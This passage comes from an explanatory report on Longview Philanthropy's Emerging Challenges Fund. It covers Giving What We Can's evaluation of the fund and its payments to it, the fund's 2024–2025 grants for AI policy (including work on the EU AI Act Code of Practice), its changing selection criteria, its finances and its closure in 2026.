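Giving What We Can therefore recommended both funds and planned to give each half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's money. Longview as a whole and the Long-Term Future Fund had each shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year, and both seemed able to grant more, so Townsend did not expect the extra donations to make either one's grants much less cost-effective in the short term. Giving What We Can chose equal shares because it had no grounds for preferring either fund. Townsend left the choice to donors with firmer views, who might consider, for example, that the Long-Term Future Fund made more grants related to AI.

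The payments listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* followed this plan to the cent. Between October 2024 and July 2026, each fund received $619,455.74, plus about £175,000 and €61,000. Payments to the Long-Term Future Fund fell behind in 2025 because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but a single transfer of $376,775 that December made up the dollar difference. Including the first two rounds of 2024, each fund received roughly $1 million. That equalled more than a quarter of everything Longview's fund had granted by the time it announced its closure.

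### The evaluation was never repeated

One of Townsend's four reasons for the recommendation was that Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option for donors. It had evaluated only two funds in this area. Townsend believed that Open Philanthropy and several other grantmakers did not take money from ordinary donors. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund did accept their donations, and Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate it in 2024.

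Giving What We Can did not re-evaluate Longview's fund in its 2024 or 2025 rounds. The 2024 round covered global health and animal welfare, and the 2025 round covered two global health evaluators. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) lists re-evaluating Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among the next priorities. In early 2026, Giving What We Can still recommended Longview's fund based on the 2023 findings.

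When Whitfield and Hoeijmakers kept another fund on their list in 2024, they relied on older evaluations because they expected the quality of a grantmaker's work to change more slowly than a single charity's programmes. This is reasonable for Longview's investigations, but the 2023 evaluation could not cover the reports that Longview itself had only just begun to write.

The fund appeared on the same list of recommendations as GiveWell, whose cost-effectiveness calculations Giving What We Can had been able to check. One donor complained that this made the catastrophic-risk funds look better vetted than they were. The evaluation's author replied that people who worry most about these risks would still want the best option available, even if the evidence for it was weaker. That is a good reason to recommend such a fund, but donors also needed to know how much weaker the evidence was. Those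 who read the full evaluation could find this stated frankly.

By the time Giving What We Can returned to catastrophic risks in 2026, both funds were closing. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight candidates and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. The organization aimed to have the results by December.

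## The grants of 2024 and 2025 and the closure of the fund

The fund granted more in 2024 than in its first two years combined. Longview Philanthropy listed grants worth $1,293,000 for that year, and 57 per cent of the money went to six European civil society organisations.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six EU civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
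| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing people with technical expertise in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advising on biosecurity and AI policy |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Convening unofficial ("Track II") talks between the United States and China |

The fund paid for technical research at Harvard and FAR.AI in 2023, but every grant listed for 2024 was for policy or diplomacy. The Council on Strategic Risks received 14 times as much as in 2022, when the fund gave it $15,000 on top of a far larger grant from Longview. Longview did not mark the 2024 grant as jointly funded, so the fund's donors could claim more of the credit for whatever it achieved.

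### The EU grants as a model

Longview wanted the European grants to exemplify the fund's strategy, which it described as "quickly supporting clear opportunities" that other philanthropists overlooked or were not well suited to support.

One part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets out obligations for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A separate document, the Code of Practice, helps developers comply. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explained in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the Code would serve this purpose while outside bodies developed technical standards.

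According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, negotiators severely weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose AI during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to the voluntary Code. Anyone who could influence the Code's drafting therefore had a chance to influence what the law would mean in practice.

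The six organisations had been invited to help with the drafting. Longview argued that providing expertise to the people implementing the Act was vital, and that donors could easily see why. It also wanted the organisations to have varied funding so that they could remain "credibly independent from any single interest group". The fund could also pay them quickly.

The argument about speed is the most convincing. Comments on a draft are of little use once the text is final. A fund that already holds its donors' money can pay for such work without waiting for a wealthy client to approve a recommendation. Longview later wrote that the fund could act on urgent opportunities within days. That would have been a big improvement on 2023, when paperwork delayed the grants, but the announcement doesn't include dates for the European payments.

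It is harder to argue that the fund made its grantees more independent. An organisation that gets most of its money from one technology billionaire has a reason not to offend that person. The fund's donors could not put the same pressure on a grantee, because each gave a small share and none chose the grants. But Longview chose them, so an organisation that hoped for a second grant still had to satisfy Longview.

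The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several donors like Longview's fund, also paid for civil society work on implementing the Act. Its *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* lists a grant of about €45,500 to BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Longview's six grantees received an average of about $122,000 each. Longview may still have been right that the field was short of money, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

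### What became of the Code

In February 2025 Euronews reported that the Code would be delayed by at least a month because the experts writing it wanted more time to incorporate feedback from industry. In March CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the European Commission, objected that the third draft had moved several risks to an appendix of voluntary measures, including the spread of child sexual abuse material and risks to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory went further and described civil society's part in the process as "Potemkin participation".

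The Code was finished by August 2025, when the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, predicted that controversy would continue but said the Code would be valuable for global AI governance.

Neither the Code's completion nor the complaints about it show whether the six grants worked. The March letter was about rights and the protection of children, while the fund existed to reduce catastrophic risks. Its grantees could have lost the argument over rights and child protection and still have improved the Code's treatment of dangerous capabilities. They could also have prevented a weaker text, which would be valuable but hard for outsiders to see. The best evidence would be a passage that the drafters changed or kept because of a grantee's work.

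Longview gives no such example in its announcement. It lists the six organisations in a single entry, without names or individual amounts, so readers cannot compare their proposals with the final text. Longview already presented the grants as its model in late 2024, months before the drafters finished. It could judge by then whether the grants suited the fund, but it was too early to tell if they had improved the Code.

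### How the two selection tests changed

In 2022 a project had to meet at least one of two criteria: a case that donors could understand, and a particular benefit from having many donors. By late 2024 the fund's page on Giving What We Can's website presented both as considerations on top of Longview's usual standards. A grantee needed a case that "most of our donors will understand and appreciate", and the fund also considered whether the project would benefit from diverse funding. According to a later version of the page, the fund preferred projects that met both criteria.

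In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy stated the first test more strictly and the second more loosely. The first now required grantees to have a "compelling, transparent, and public case" that appealed to a wide range of donors. On the second, Longview wrote that certain organisations "sometimes" benefited from the fund's many donors when they had to show their independence from major funders and industry, and that its grantees "often, though not always" passed this second test.

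This was probably a more accurate account of how the fund had worked all along. In August 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $5,119,246, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*. The fund's grant that year was $150,000, about 3 per cent of that amount. It could help the centre do more work but could hardly make it independent of its largest known funder.

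The looser test also weakened the case for a separate public fund. If a grantee did not need many donors, Longview could just as well have recommended it to one of its wealthy clients. The fund would still have given small donors a way to support Longview's choices, but the grantee would not have benefited from having many donors.

### Six grants in 2025

Longview announced its 2025 annual report on 19 November 2025. According to the announcement, which describes the grants by type and leaves the details to the report, the fund made six grants that year. Some grantees worked in the United States and Europe on policy for the most advanced AI systems. Their work included training people for government jobs, placing them in those jobs, and arranging talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others researched what AI systems could do, whether they could make biological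 weapons easier to develop, and how rapid progress in AI might affect society.

The placement work and the talks resemble the work funded by the 2024 grants to the Horizon Institute and Pacific Forum. The newer grants may have been renewals, though the announcement gives no names or amounts.

AI had come to dominate the fund. Every kind of work in the announcement involves AI, and the announcement includes biological and military risks only where they overlap with AI. In its first two rounds, the fund had spent about a third of its money on biosecurity and 9 per cent on nuclear work. Longview still described the fund as covering emerging technologies in general, and some of the 2025 grants may have had a wider scope than their summaries. But a donor who mainly wanted to prevent natural pandemics or an accidental nuclear war had less reason to choose the fund than in 2022.

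### What Longview told small and large donors

After Giving What We Can's evaluation, Longview had the chance to publish the more even-handed reports that Townsend had asked for. When it announced the 2024 report, Longview promised a summary of each new project, its theory of change and the grantee's record, along with updates on the previous year's grants. It did not mention arguments against the grants or predictions of what they would achieve, in either that announcement or the 2025 one.

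Longview did not identify a failed grant in either announcement, although it accepts that many will fail. It gives the philanthropists it advises counterarguments, predictions and a plan for monitoring each grant's results. If it had shared these with the fund's donors, they could have checked later whether a grant had met expectations. Longview may have had good reasons to keep some of this private, since frank criticism can embarrass a grantee or make it less willing to share information. But that would not explain leaving out a simple prediction, such as how many people a placement programme would place.

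The 2024 announcement drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the discussion under the 2025 announcement was entirely about Longview's private funds. One commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but doubted the value of the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the possible wellbeing of AI systems. The fund's manager replied that roughly half of the money went to building up the field and roughly 40 per cent to research. This reply was more candid about the private fund's priorities than the announcement was about the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants.

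### Adding up the money

The fund's listed grants come to $175,000 for 2022, $732,000 for 2023 and $1,293,000 for 2024, or $2.2 million in total. The closing notice gives a total of more than $3.5 million, so the remaining $1.3 million or more must have gone out in 2025 or the first part of 2026.

This fits with Longview's statement that donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025. If the fund made no other grants before the notice, the six grants of 2025 averaged more than $200,000 each. Joint funding makes little difference to the calculation, because only one of the 2024 grants, the $50,000 for Pacific Forum, is marked as jointly funded. For 2023, Longview described its partners' money as additional, so the listed amounts appear to be the fund's own.

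The number of donors is less clear. Longview attributed the $1.5 million to 2,171 donors in 2025, which would be an average of about $690 each. But according to the closing notice, "more than 2,000 donors" had contributed since 2022. The 2,171 may therefore include everyone who had given since 2022, in which case the average for those who gave in 2025 was higher than $690.

On either reading, the fund had grown. Donors gave about $750,000 in its first year, half as much as in 2025. But Longview as a whole had directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects by November 2025, and donations to the fund that year equalled at most 3 per cent of that amount. A consortium that Longview helped launch in 2025 to revive nuclear philanthropy had $10 million, nearly three times what the fund granted in its lifetime.

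Longview had also set up a private alternative for AI. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. It could also respond to urgent opportunities, so the public fund was no longer clearly faster. Longview offers its first report on these grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000.

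### Why Longview closed the fund

Longview's closing notice is undated but was online by 17 July 2026. In it, Longview said that running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention", while its comparative advantage was in advising major donors. It called the decision difficult and said it was proud of the fund's work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a staff member needs a month to prepare public reports and answer questions from donors who together give $1.5 million a year. In the same month, that person could help one client decide how to give $5 million. Even if the public fund does a lot of good, Longview may do more if the staff member helps the client instead. The comparison would change if public donors provided something the client could not, such as visible independence for a grantee. By 2025, Longview was claiming that benefit for only some of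 its grants.

The notice gives no figures for staff time, so we can't tell how much the closure saved. In November 2025 Longview had just expanded to six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, and it was still inviting the public to donate for grants in 2026. The closure therefore reflected a choice about how to use its staff, not a general shortage of them. The notice doesn't cite falling donations or disappointing results as reasons.

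Longview promised that donations already in progress would go into a final grant round if Giving What We Can received them by 30 September 2026. It planned the round for late 2026 and a final report before the end of the year. In late November its website still described the report as planned. The last round will raise the fund's total above the figure in the notice, and the report will be Longview's last obvious chance to explain what became of the grants from 2024 onwards.

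### Where donors could go next

Longview directed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The referral was awkward because the Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which were closing.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed for a different reason. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers explained that they had decided to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended. EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will for now support biosecurity and nuclear work only where these overlap with AI. It therefore does not replace a fund that covers all three risks.

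Giving What We Can decided it could not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. Only the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation in 2026, so Giving What We Can planned a broader set of evaluations for early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to take part.

Money that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 would still go to the two closing funds for their last rounds. Giving What We Can would probably give a share of later donations to the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund if the evaluation went well. It did not expect to give that fund everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risks. It would hold the rest until the 2027 evaluations. If these found no suitable fund, Giving What We Can's own researchers expected to choose grants with expert advice.

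Waiting is harmful if good projects need money now, but sending the donations to funds that Giving What We Can had not examined would have undermined its reason for doing evaluations. Donors can avoid the delay by giving to the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Giving What We Can lists on its website as promising options but does not yet recommend.

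Small donors can therefore still support Longview's nuclear grants, but they can no longer support its grants in AI, the field that had received most of the fund's money.
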